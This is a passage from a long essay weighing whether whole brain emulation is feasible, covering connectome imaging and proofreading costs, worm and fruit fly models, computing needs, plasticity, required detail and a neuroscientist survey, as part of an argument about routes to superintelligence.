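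The largest pieces of mouse and human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, are each about one cubic millimetre. The human piece is less than a millionth of the brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce more than a million times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer compression methods can shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would still leave an enormous amount to store.

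Expansion microscopy may replace the electron microscope for much of this work. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. So researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and make it swell until its parts are far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and reached an effective resolution of 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth, enough to trace densely packed neurons. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that speed, a single microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain.

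That figure is less hopeless than it sounds, because the work is easy to divide among many microscopes and faster ones exist. One scans a whole expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its images are much too coarse to trace every connection. Nobody has yet combined that speed with the finer resolution.

### Tracing the neurons and what it costs

Software then follows each neuron from image to image. Its mistakes are splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and merges, which join two separate neurons. Merges are especially harmful because they give the model connections the animal never had. People therefore proofread the results, which took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons, but a mouse neuron is larger and more branched and can take 40 hours or more. In the human sample,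 the software found about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread 104 of them when the data came out.

Proofreading used to account for most of the cost of mapping a brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, is designed to reduce the proofreading cost. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores whether the result looks like a neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins without human review. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If the saving held across a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for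 proofreading would drop to $90–260 million. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins, and each neuron makes its own combination. Antibodies then stain the proteins one after another, which gives each cell a barcode. If each protein is simply present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but a barcode only has to distinguish a neuron from others nearby. In mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour, and the method matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The method may be harder to use on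 people, since the viruses presumably have to reach neurons that are still alive.

In today's money, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on small animals costs about $100. That 165-fold fall took almost forty years. For a whole map to cost around a billion dollars, the price has to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. Proofreading alone has cost about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Reaching the human figure would take a further 10,000-fold fall from $100, even though human neurons are much bigger than a fly's.

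However, a project could spend more than a billion dollars. Schons extrapolates that if software takes over nearly all the proofreading, a first human map would cost about a hundred billion dollars with equipment at present prices, or a little over a dollar per neuron. That would be an extraordinary sum for a neuroscience project, but not an impossible one.

### Molecules that the images don't show

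Electron microscope images show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. A synapse may excite the next neuron or inhibit it, strongly or weakly, depending on molecules that look alike in these images or don't appear at all. Expansion microscopy helps here too, because researchers can stain the swollen tissue with fluorescent antibodies that mark particular proteins. They have mapped more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. Neuroscientists disagree about how many a working emulation would need.

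Neurons can influence each other chemically without being wired together, so a simulation based only on wiring misses some of their signals. In one experiment, researchers switched on neurons in a worm's head with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues cite other work that matched 461 pairs of such chemicals and receptors in the worm, and they found no simulation of the worm that included these pairs.

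### Fitting the model

A programmer now has to turn a wiring diagram, some chemistry and some recordings into equations. Each neuron in the model has adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after firing, and the programmer changes them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Schons thinks getting the data to set these numbers is the central difficulty, more than computing power.

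A model that fits the data well may still be the wrong model. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues infer from how the errors shrank with more training data that predicting 180 steps ahead, rather than about 20, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks don't have the worm's wiring.

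Plasticity is harder still, because learning depends on how synapses change over hours and days, while slicing a brain captures a single moment. Most models keep their connections fixed. There has been some progress. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study of the elephantnose fish in which a team combined a wiring map of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. A model with the wrong plasticity rules could behave normally for a while and then fail to learn, or learn the wrong things. This matters for the emulation route because an emulated scientist who couldn't remember recent experiments would be of little use for building a more intelligent system.

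### Giving the brain a body

Brains respond to the world through bodies, so a proper test of an emulation needs a body too, usually a virtual one. Researchers have to decide which neurons the virtual eyes and legs should stimulate, and how the firing of motor neurons should move the joints. When they lack the measurements for this, they often train another neural network to make these connections.

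Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how badly this can mislead people. They attached the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial network, trained by trial and error to imitate real flies, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network they had added.

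Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of emulation. It is better to test whether a model predicts recordings that were not used to fit it, the effects of silencing a particular neuron, and the animal's behavior in new situations. The field has no agreed set of such tests. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* welcomed it as a counterpoint to the sensationalism around brain simulation, but complained that it oversold how complete the existing wiring maps are.

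### Where each animal stands

The table compares the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete since 1986, now about ten maps | About half | 136 neurons in a virtual body, crawling towards food |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80%, at roughly one frame a second | Single circuits, plus software that predicts brain-wide activity |
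| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Most of the brain's volume, but without separating every cell | Whole brain with simple neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | About 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | About 100 from one probe | 86 billion very simple neurons with guessed wiring |

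The zebrafish is the most promising vertebrate, because its larvae are transparent. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Januszewski and Jain write that a preliminary version of the combined data is now public. Researchers would need data like this to learn how a brain's structure predicts its activity. The dataset covers only one fish, took hundreds of attempts, and has cost more than $10 million since 2019, though Schons expects later datasets to be much cheaper.

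### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Sceptics often bring up the worm C. elegans, and they have a point. Its wiring has been known since 1986, and computers from the 1980s could have run a simple model of its 300 or so neurons. If people haven't been able to emulate the worm in forty years, emulating a human brain with 86 billion neurons may seem absurd.

But the 1986 map left out most of what a model needs. It gave no synaptic strengths. Many worm neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of them. The worm also relies heavily on chemicals that drift between neurons, which wiring maps omit. The map also combined parts of several worms, and even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

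Recording the worm's neurons is hard too. The worm is transparent, but it bends constantly, and its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that can't move and less than a third in one that can. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and they needed many more years to do it while recording the rest of the brain.

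OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that crawls. When its developers described it in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm couldn't sense its own movements. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, signals go both ways. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical like a real worm. But its developers checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements, and they adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the overall activity looked right, so the model could behave like a real worm without working the way one does.

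In 2023 another group proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to see how it responds. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments, a lot for one laboratory but modest for a large scientific project. So the worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough and that enthusiasts underestimated the work. It is much weaker evidence that emulation will never succeed, because researchers know which measurements are missing and have only recently been able to make many of them.

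### What the fly models can do

The fruit fly has given the most encouraging results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, with over 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. They used the simplest kind of spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. Every neuron in the model had the same properties. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

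wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses in the map and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. W is a single constant for the whole brain, and it was the only number that Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

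They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to various tastes, and which were necessary or sufficient for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. They had tuned W on the feeding circuit, so some of the predictions weren't independent of the tuning. But one constant can't contain enough information to predict 164 results, so most of the information must have come from the wiring.

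This is a success for the idea behind emulation, but it covers only a small part of what a fly does. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no plasticity and almost no neuromodulation, so it fails Zanichelli and colleagues' test even though it includes about 90% of the brain's neurons. And flies may be an unusually easy case. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that their brains are very similar from one fly to the next and that the wiring drives much of their behaviour, while learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

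On 8 March 2026 a San Francisco startup announced that it had gone further. Its co-founder Andregg (2026) made the claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Andregg gave the virtual fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91%, but that appears to be the score of the 2024 model, which had no body.

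Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program works out what the body senses, stimulates the matching neurons, calculates the brain's response and moves the body. For example, virtual dust stimulates touch neurons in the antennae. Activity then spreads through the wiring to neurons that trigger cleaning, and the front legs start to brush.

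The brain model moves the legs through separate controllers, which their developers had already trained to imitate walking flies. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but the program reads only a handful. Two steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Eon Systems compares this approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They describe the fly's vision as "decorative" for now, because it has little effect on behaviour. The simulated fly has no hunger and can't learn.

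The worm-and-fly chimera applies only in part. The smooth walking isn't evidence for the brain model, because the controllers produce it. But the team didn't train a network to extract useful behaviour from arbitrary neural activity, and the fly cleans itself because the right circuit becomes active. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* fairly argues that nobody in the field would have objected if the company had claimed only to be the first to join wiring-based brain and body models in a closed loop. "Uploaded" suggests a complete fly, and the model is far from complete.

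The company lacked, among other things, a brain map and a nerve cord map from the same fly. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. On 3 September 2026 Janelia, Google and other collaborators published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, so researchers can follow signals from the senses through the brain and towards the muscles. Earlier brain maps were all of females, and Janelia scientists can now compare the wiring behind courtship and aggression in the two sexes.

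Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project that plays Doom. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity works the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells as punishment. A second project plays Super Mario, and its Mario jumps around but keeps bumping into walls.

Mineault looked at the code behind as many of these demonstrations as he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of them, the fly's wiring doesn't carry signals all the way from the senses to an action. In one, a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, or adjusted the wiring's own connections until the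 game went well. In either case the success comes from the training, and the map hardly matters. Mineault adds that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of each cell. He is glad that the public is playing with the data, and he thinks some real science may come of it.

### Running a human brain

The computing needed to emulate a human brain depends on how detailed the model of each neuron is. A point-neuron model treats the whole cell as a single unit. A five-compartment model divides it into five parts with their own voltages, which captures some of the processing in the cell's branches. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on which of these models is used. Multiplying by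 the 86 billion neurons in a human brain gives a rough figure for a human, although human neurons may need more.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | About 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.3 petabytes |
| Five compartments per neuron | About 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | About 2.6 petabytes |

Schons gives a similar amount of memory, 1 to 3 petabytes, but about 10¹⁹ operations a second, about thirty times the higher figure in the table, so estimates of computing power are very uncertain. He equates his figure to about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. Developers already use machines of that size, so a lack of raw computing power is unlikely to stop emulation. Memory is a tighter constraint. The largest GPUs of 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so the more detailed model would fill about 9,000 of them, and the chips would spend much of their time waiting for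 data from one another.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran into this problem in 2024, when they simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs. The program ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. Schons blames communication between the chips for most of the delay. The simulation was also much simpler than a brain, as its neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, five to ten times fewer than in reality. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons, let alone their connections. They demonstrated that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody had measured how those neurons should be connected.

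### An estimate for the first human emulation

Schons used to think the idea was absurd but changed his mind after a year of research. He now expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, in three to eight years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same range for both animals and said a human emulation was a few decades away. Its article is about the 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write, so it isn't independent support.

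If that first step succeeds, Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and writes that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. A human emulation might therefore not arrive until about 2100.

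Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. It seems very unlikely to succeed, since there is no map of a mouse brain to start from. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the means to map the rest by 2033.

Schons's estimate depends on several other things going well. Someone has to invest about $100 million in small brains first, and researchers have to turn scattered laboratory work into something like an industrial process. Equipment also has to get cheaper, because he estimates tens of billions of dollars for the whole project, but a hundred billion for a first human wiring map alone at present prices. Most importantly, researchers have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. He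 doubts that AI will speed everything up, because much of the work is handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done. His estimate is also for a generic human brain, assembled from many people's data and without any particular person's memories. This makes little difference to the sceptic, because a generic human mind could do research too.

Even if she thinks Schons is far too optimistic and doubles or triples his estimate of the wait, she has only an argument for "not soon". To support "never", she would have to argue that one of his conditions can't be met however much is spent. He doesn't say how likely the first condition is to be met, but if his forecast for small brains is roughly right, she will find out by about 2034 whether it is.

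## Judging whether the obstacles to emulation are permanent

A single permanent obstacle could be enough to rule out emulation, since a copied brain that lacks an essential part won't work. But most of the obstacles that neuroscientists describe are very large rather than permanent. The conditions that would make an obstacle permanent depend on what kind it is.

Some of the obstacles are matters of cost and scale, such as the millions of slices and the years of proofreading. These are permanent only if emulating a human brain will always cost more than anyone is willing to pay. Schons's figure for a first human wiring map, a hundred billion dollars at present prices, is less than half of what the Apollo programme cost in today's money. People might never want an emulation that badly, but in the formula for "never", that possibility falls under d, the credence in a lasting stop, not under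 e.

Other obstacles are gaps in knowledge. For example, nobody can yet predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and molecules. Such a gap is permanent only if every way of closing it fails, including indirect ways and ways nobody has thought of. Some gaps are permanent. For instance, nobody will ever know what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, because the meal was a single event that left no trace. But neurons work by the same rules every day in billions of animals, so researchers can always run another experiment.

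Limits of physics look more promising for the sceptic, because more funding doesn't change them. But she has to show both that a law rules something out and that emulation needs that thing. Light scattering, for example, will always prevent ordinary microscopes from filming single cells deep inside a living human brain. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, named tiny probes that record inside living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors, though they still thought success was the most likely outcome. But as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, mapping a dead brain avoids these limits, because fixed tissue doesn't move and researchers can take as long as they like. The limit on live recording rules out emulation only if nothing else can supply the missing information.

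### Learning rules that nobody can watch at work

The sceptic's best candidate is probably plasticity. Write w for the strength of a synapse now and w′ for its strength a day later. A plasticity rule P connects them:

w′ = P(w, activity, chemistry).

To discover P, a researcher would like to know a synapse's strength at the start of the day (w), its strength at the end (w′), and everything that happened in between. But the microscopes that show a synapse in full detail work only on dead, sliced tissue, so she can use them to measure only one of the two strengths.

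A small mistake in P could matter a lot. If a faulty rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% each day and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be 38 times too strong after ten years. Real brains have processes that limit such errors, but researchers would have to get the rules for those right as well. *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that the relevant processes range from ones that take less than a millisecond to learning that takes years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the longest recordings of neural activity in any species cover at most a hundredth of the animal's life.

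However, researchers can study how synapses change without measuring the same synapse twice. Astronomers worked out how stars age by comparing many stars of different ages. Similarly, researchers can give many neurons the same experience, preserve some after a minute and others after an hour or a week, and compare the results. But this method yields averages, and several different rules for how synapses change can produce the same averages.

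Other methods can help to choose between those rules. Light microscopes show less detail than electron microscopes, but they can follow individual dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit, for weeks near the surface of a living mouse's brain. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes experiments in which scientists forced an animal to recall a memory, erased one, or created one artificially. A rule for one type of synapse should hold, at least roughly, for billions of synapses, so researchers don't have to rediscover it for every brain. They can also test a candidate rule by building it into a model of a fly and seeing whether the model learns what flies learn.

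This obstacle would be permanent only if learning depended on something that all these methods together could never reveal in any animal. The sceptic's claim is most defensible for people, because some human learning takes years and researchers are not allowed to do to people what they do to mice. That could leave a gap in knowledge for a very long time, but the gap is probably narrower than it seems, since mice and people use much of the same molecular machinery to learn.

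### How much detail a copy needs

The rules for whole neurons might not be enough if thinking depends on individual molecules inside them. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) asks which properties of a brain are the "relevant properties", all of which an emulation has to reproduce. If the wiring is enough, emulation seems feasible, though extremely hard to engineer. If the copy must match the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks emulation is out of reach in the short term, which for him includes the 2060s.

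Much of Mandelbaum's doubt is about consciousness. A belief is plausibly defined by the job it does in the mind, so a copy with the right connections might have beliefs. He finds it less plausible that the experience of seeing green can be defined this way. This part of his case doesn't support scepticism about superintelligence, which doesn't require experiences. Mandelbaum also accepts that nothing rules out emulation in advance unless the mind is somehow outside the physical realm. He concludes that emulation is no more compelling than other routes to superintelligence, but *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that he never discusses the other routes.

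A better argument for her view concerns memory. Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, discusses the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King's argument that the brain must have a memory it can write to and read from, as a computer does. He doubts that this memory is in the synapses. If memories were stored in molecules inside the cells, a wiring map would miss them. Dendritic spines in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, disappear when the tissue is chilled and come back in the same places when it warms up. Since people can keep their memories through deep cooling, the spines can hardly be the only place memories are stored.

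In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in synaptic connections and their strengths. But a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. Most thought that atomic detail could be ignored. Expansion microscopy already supplies some of this molecular information, for a few proteins at a time.

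In the worst case, an emulation would have to represent all of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. At one byte each, that would take tens of billions of times as much memory as a model based on neurons. If engineers could store a byte in a thousand atoms, five tonnes of silicon would still be enough to hold it. But measuring the particles might well be impossible.

There is good reason to doubt that emulation would require recording the exact position of every molecule. Molecules at body temperature jostle constantly, and cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, yet people remember their childhoods. Whatever stores those memories can't depend on exactly where each molecule is. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add in *Structural brain preservation* (2024) that the brain's molecules come in closely correlated groups, so researchers could estimate some missing ones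 from the rest.

Quantum mechanics does set one absolute limit, which is that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). If a person's mind depended on the exact quantum state of her brain, nobody could ever duplicate it. But only 5.2% of the survey's respondents thought that reading a memory would require quantum-level properties. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from making another brain of the same general kind, which already happens in human pregnancy.

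The level of detail an emulation needs is a permanent obstacle only if the brain has no complete set of rules above the level of single molecules or atoms. Zanichelli and colleagues call whether it has such rules a strictly empirical question. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists don't agree on what "good enough" means. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, points out that the answer also depends on the purpose. This disagreement should make the sceptic less certain either way, and it gives her no particular reason to expect the worst case.

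### What a still image leaves out

A scan of a dead brain doesn't show the signals that were passing between its neurons, and the chemicals that fix the tissue erase the differences in charge that drove them. The sceptic can argue that something essential was lost with that activity. Many neuroscientists seem to agree. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what people would need to read a memory from a brain, besides a static snapshot that included the molecules, the most common answer, chosen by 46.5%, was measurements of changing neural activity.

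Surgery provides evidence for part of this claim. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, then warm her up again. According to McKenzie and colleagues, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some people whose hearts stopped from cold in avalanches have also recovered without losing either. In animals, drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory if given around the time of training, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later. Long-term memory therefore seems to lie in structures that persist when electrical activity stops.

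This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a cooled brain keeps its own structure and restarts itself, while a scan keeps only what the chemicals preserve and the microscope can detect. The operations show that the information is somewhere in the structure, but not that any existing method can read it. Short-term memories probably depend on ongoing activity, so an emulated woman might wake up with no memory of the last few minutes before her death, though that wouldn't stop her from doing research.

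In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie thinks the respondents' main objection is that a model would need recordings from each particular brain. He considers this very unlikely, because researchers could learn from separate experiments how structure determines activity in general. He isn't neutral, since he works for an organisation that preserves brains, but the operations support his view. The loss would be permanent only if the essential information survived a complete shutdown of activity yet left no structural trace that anyone could ever detect.

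### Turing's Wager

Another argument for permanence comes from a puzzle that Alan Turing (1950) set in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He had written a program for the computer at Manchester that used only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies, within a thousand years, to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) applies this to neuroscience. A brain has tens of thousands of inputs and performs far more complicated calculations than Turing's program did, so working out its equations should take even longer.

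The numbers are discouraging. Trying every sixteen-figure number at two seconds each would take around 600 million years. Even if each unit of storage held only one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

But the puzzle is so hard because the investigator can't look inside the machine. If she could read the 1,000 units of storage, she could copy the program onto another machine of the same type and run it without understanding any of it. Scanning a brain is similar, since it records structure as well as behaviour. Thwaites and colleagues concede that measurements inside the computer would narrow the search, and that the same is true of brains. They also write that the wager shows that modelling the brain is time-consuming, not impossible.

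They remain pessimistic partly because they want equations for what the mind does. Three of the most requested terms in a Cambridge database of brain equations are "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", and nobody has an equation for any of them. People who build an emulation need only the rules for neurons and synapses. Finding those rules is still part of the puzzle, because a copied program is useless on a machine whose instructions nobody knows. But researchers can look inside a neuron too, and similar inputs to a neuron mostly produce similar responses, whereas Turing's program presumably scrambled its numbers so that similar inputs produced unrelated ones.

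The wager is a much better objection to reconstructing someone from what she has said and written. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a diary contains far less information than it would take to specify its writer's brain.

Turing was arguing against people who thought that humans couldn't be machines because nobody could state complete laws for their behaviour. He wrote that he knew of no circumstances in which people could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." His program followed exact laws that no observer could find, so failing to find laws doesn't show that there are none.

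### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey between August and October 2024. They emailed 305 people who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or on related topics, and 4,125 people with abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They offered the engram experts $75 and the others $20. Among people with working addresses, 12.1% of the experts and 7.3% of the others responded. In total, 312 people responded and 230 finished the survey.

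With so few responses, the sample could easily be biased. Enthusiasm for emulation can't have drawn people in, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. But CryoDAO, a cryopreservation research association, funded the work, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors hold positions in organisations that preserve brains or bodies. The team has made the questions and answers public.

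Two of the questions were about what is possible in theory. Suppose that researchers have a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, along with many recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could build an emulation that accurately reproduced that animal's long-term memory behaviour. If researchers had also recorded from the animal's own brain cells beforehand, the median rose to 62%. These medians may hide a split among respondents, because answers to a related question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, clustered around 10% and 75%.

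The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These medians are hard to reconcile with the other answers. Someone who gives emulation a 62% chance of being possible even in theory shouldn't be 90% confident that a human emulation will exist by 2200. Perhaps respondents thought future scientists would have better data than the question allowed, or treated "90% confident" as a request for a late date. Either way, the exact figures are unreliable.

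According to the paper's discussion section, only 10.3% of respondents gave less than a 10% chance of a human emulation ever being achievable, which is the figure most relevant to "never". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, and respondents weren't asked for it directly. Respondents could choose dates up to 2200 or "Never", so the figure is probably the share who chose "Never" as the date by which they would be 10% confident. That would be roughly two dozen people, a few of whom may have meant "after 2200", which wasn't an option.

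If that reading is right, at most about one respondent in ten was as sure as the sceptic needs to be that emulation will fail. The true share is probably smaller, because she needs a credence of about 0.95 or more and these respondents only had to be above 0.9. They also weren't imagining a future in which all software had failed, which is what e assumes. These are only the opinions of a small, self-selected group about something nobody has done. But only a minority confidently denied that human emulation will happen, even though these scientists know how hard it is to record from a mouse.

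### A particular person or any working mind

The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose responses would be indistinguishable from those of the original brain. But the emulation route to superintelligence needs only a working human mind that can keep learning. A faithful copy of a particular person would be such a mind, so emulation is at least as likely to produce a working mind as a faithful copy, and could be much more likely to. Someone who loses twenty years of memories after a head injury may still speak, reason and learn a new job, and an emulation with similar damage could be just as capable.

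The difference may be smaller than this suggests. Language, arithmetic and the ability to design an experiment are also long-term memories, and a mind without them would be like a newborn's. Its makers would have to raise it, which they could do only if they had the plasticity rules right. An emulation might also reproduce an animal's old memories perfectly but be unable to form new ones. That might satisfy the wording of the 40% and 62% questions without being enough for the emulation route to superintelligence.

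On balance, emulation should seem more likely if it only has to produce a generic mind rather than a copy of a particular person. The estimate should rise most for a sceptic who mainly doubts that a scan can capture one person's memories, and hardly at all for one who doubts that anyone will discover how synapses change.

### Slow progress and physical possibility

Slow progress does not show that emulation is impossible. In 2013 the European Commission awarded a billion euros to the Human Brain Project, which aimed to build an accurate mathematical model of the brain. Thwaites and colleagues recount that the project had to scale back its ambitions after widespread criticism from scientists. This is a good reason to distrust optimistic dates. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, so almost everybody would expect there to be none in 2026, whether they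 think it will take a century or never happen.

Emulating the worm is a better test. The median respondent was 90% confident that somebody would do it by 2055. If people have made a serious effort and still can't do it in the 2060s, the sceptic will have much stronger evidence than she has today. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that with current knowledge it was hard to imagine how anyone could transfer a human mind to a machine, but he didn't rule it out.

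Her opponents can make the opposite mistake and assume that emulation will happen because it is physically possible. *Free Agency and Determinism*, a paper on free will and computation, quotes the familiar argument from physics that computers can in principle simulate a brain, whether or not anyone knows how to do it in practice. Linssen and Koene likewise see no fundamental reason why people couldn't build a simulation that behaves just like a particular human brain. They may well be right. But nobody will ever reconstruct a burnt letter from its ash, smoke and heat, even though the laws of physics seem to allow that too.

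To argue that emulation will eventually happen, and not just that it is possible, an optimist needs evidence that the difficulties shrink as people work on them. Mapping provides some, because its cost per neuron has fallen so far. There is no comparable evidence yet for plasticity. Researchers can explain learning in a few circuits, such as the one in the elephantnose fish, but nobody knows how well those explanations will apply to a human cortex. A sceptic can reasonably give e a high value because of this. But so far she knows only that people haven't found the remaining rules, and to justify 0.95 she would need some evidence that they can't be found.

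## Getting from a human-level mind to superintelligence

Even if people learn to emulate a brain, the first emulation will be no cleverer than the person it was copied from. A sceptic can therefore accept that both routes lead to human-level AI but deny that either leads further. In the formula for "never", this denial determines k, her credence that emulation never leads to superintelligence even though people achieve it. It also raises s, because software that stops at the human level never suffices for superintelligence either.

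### Extension and amplification

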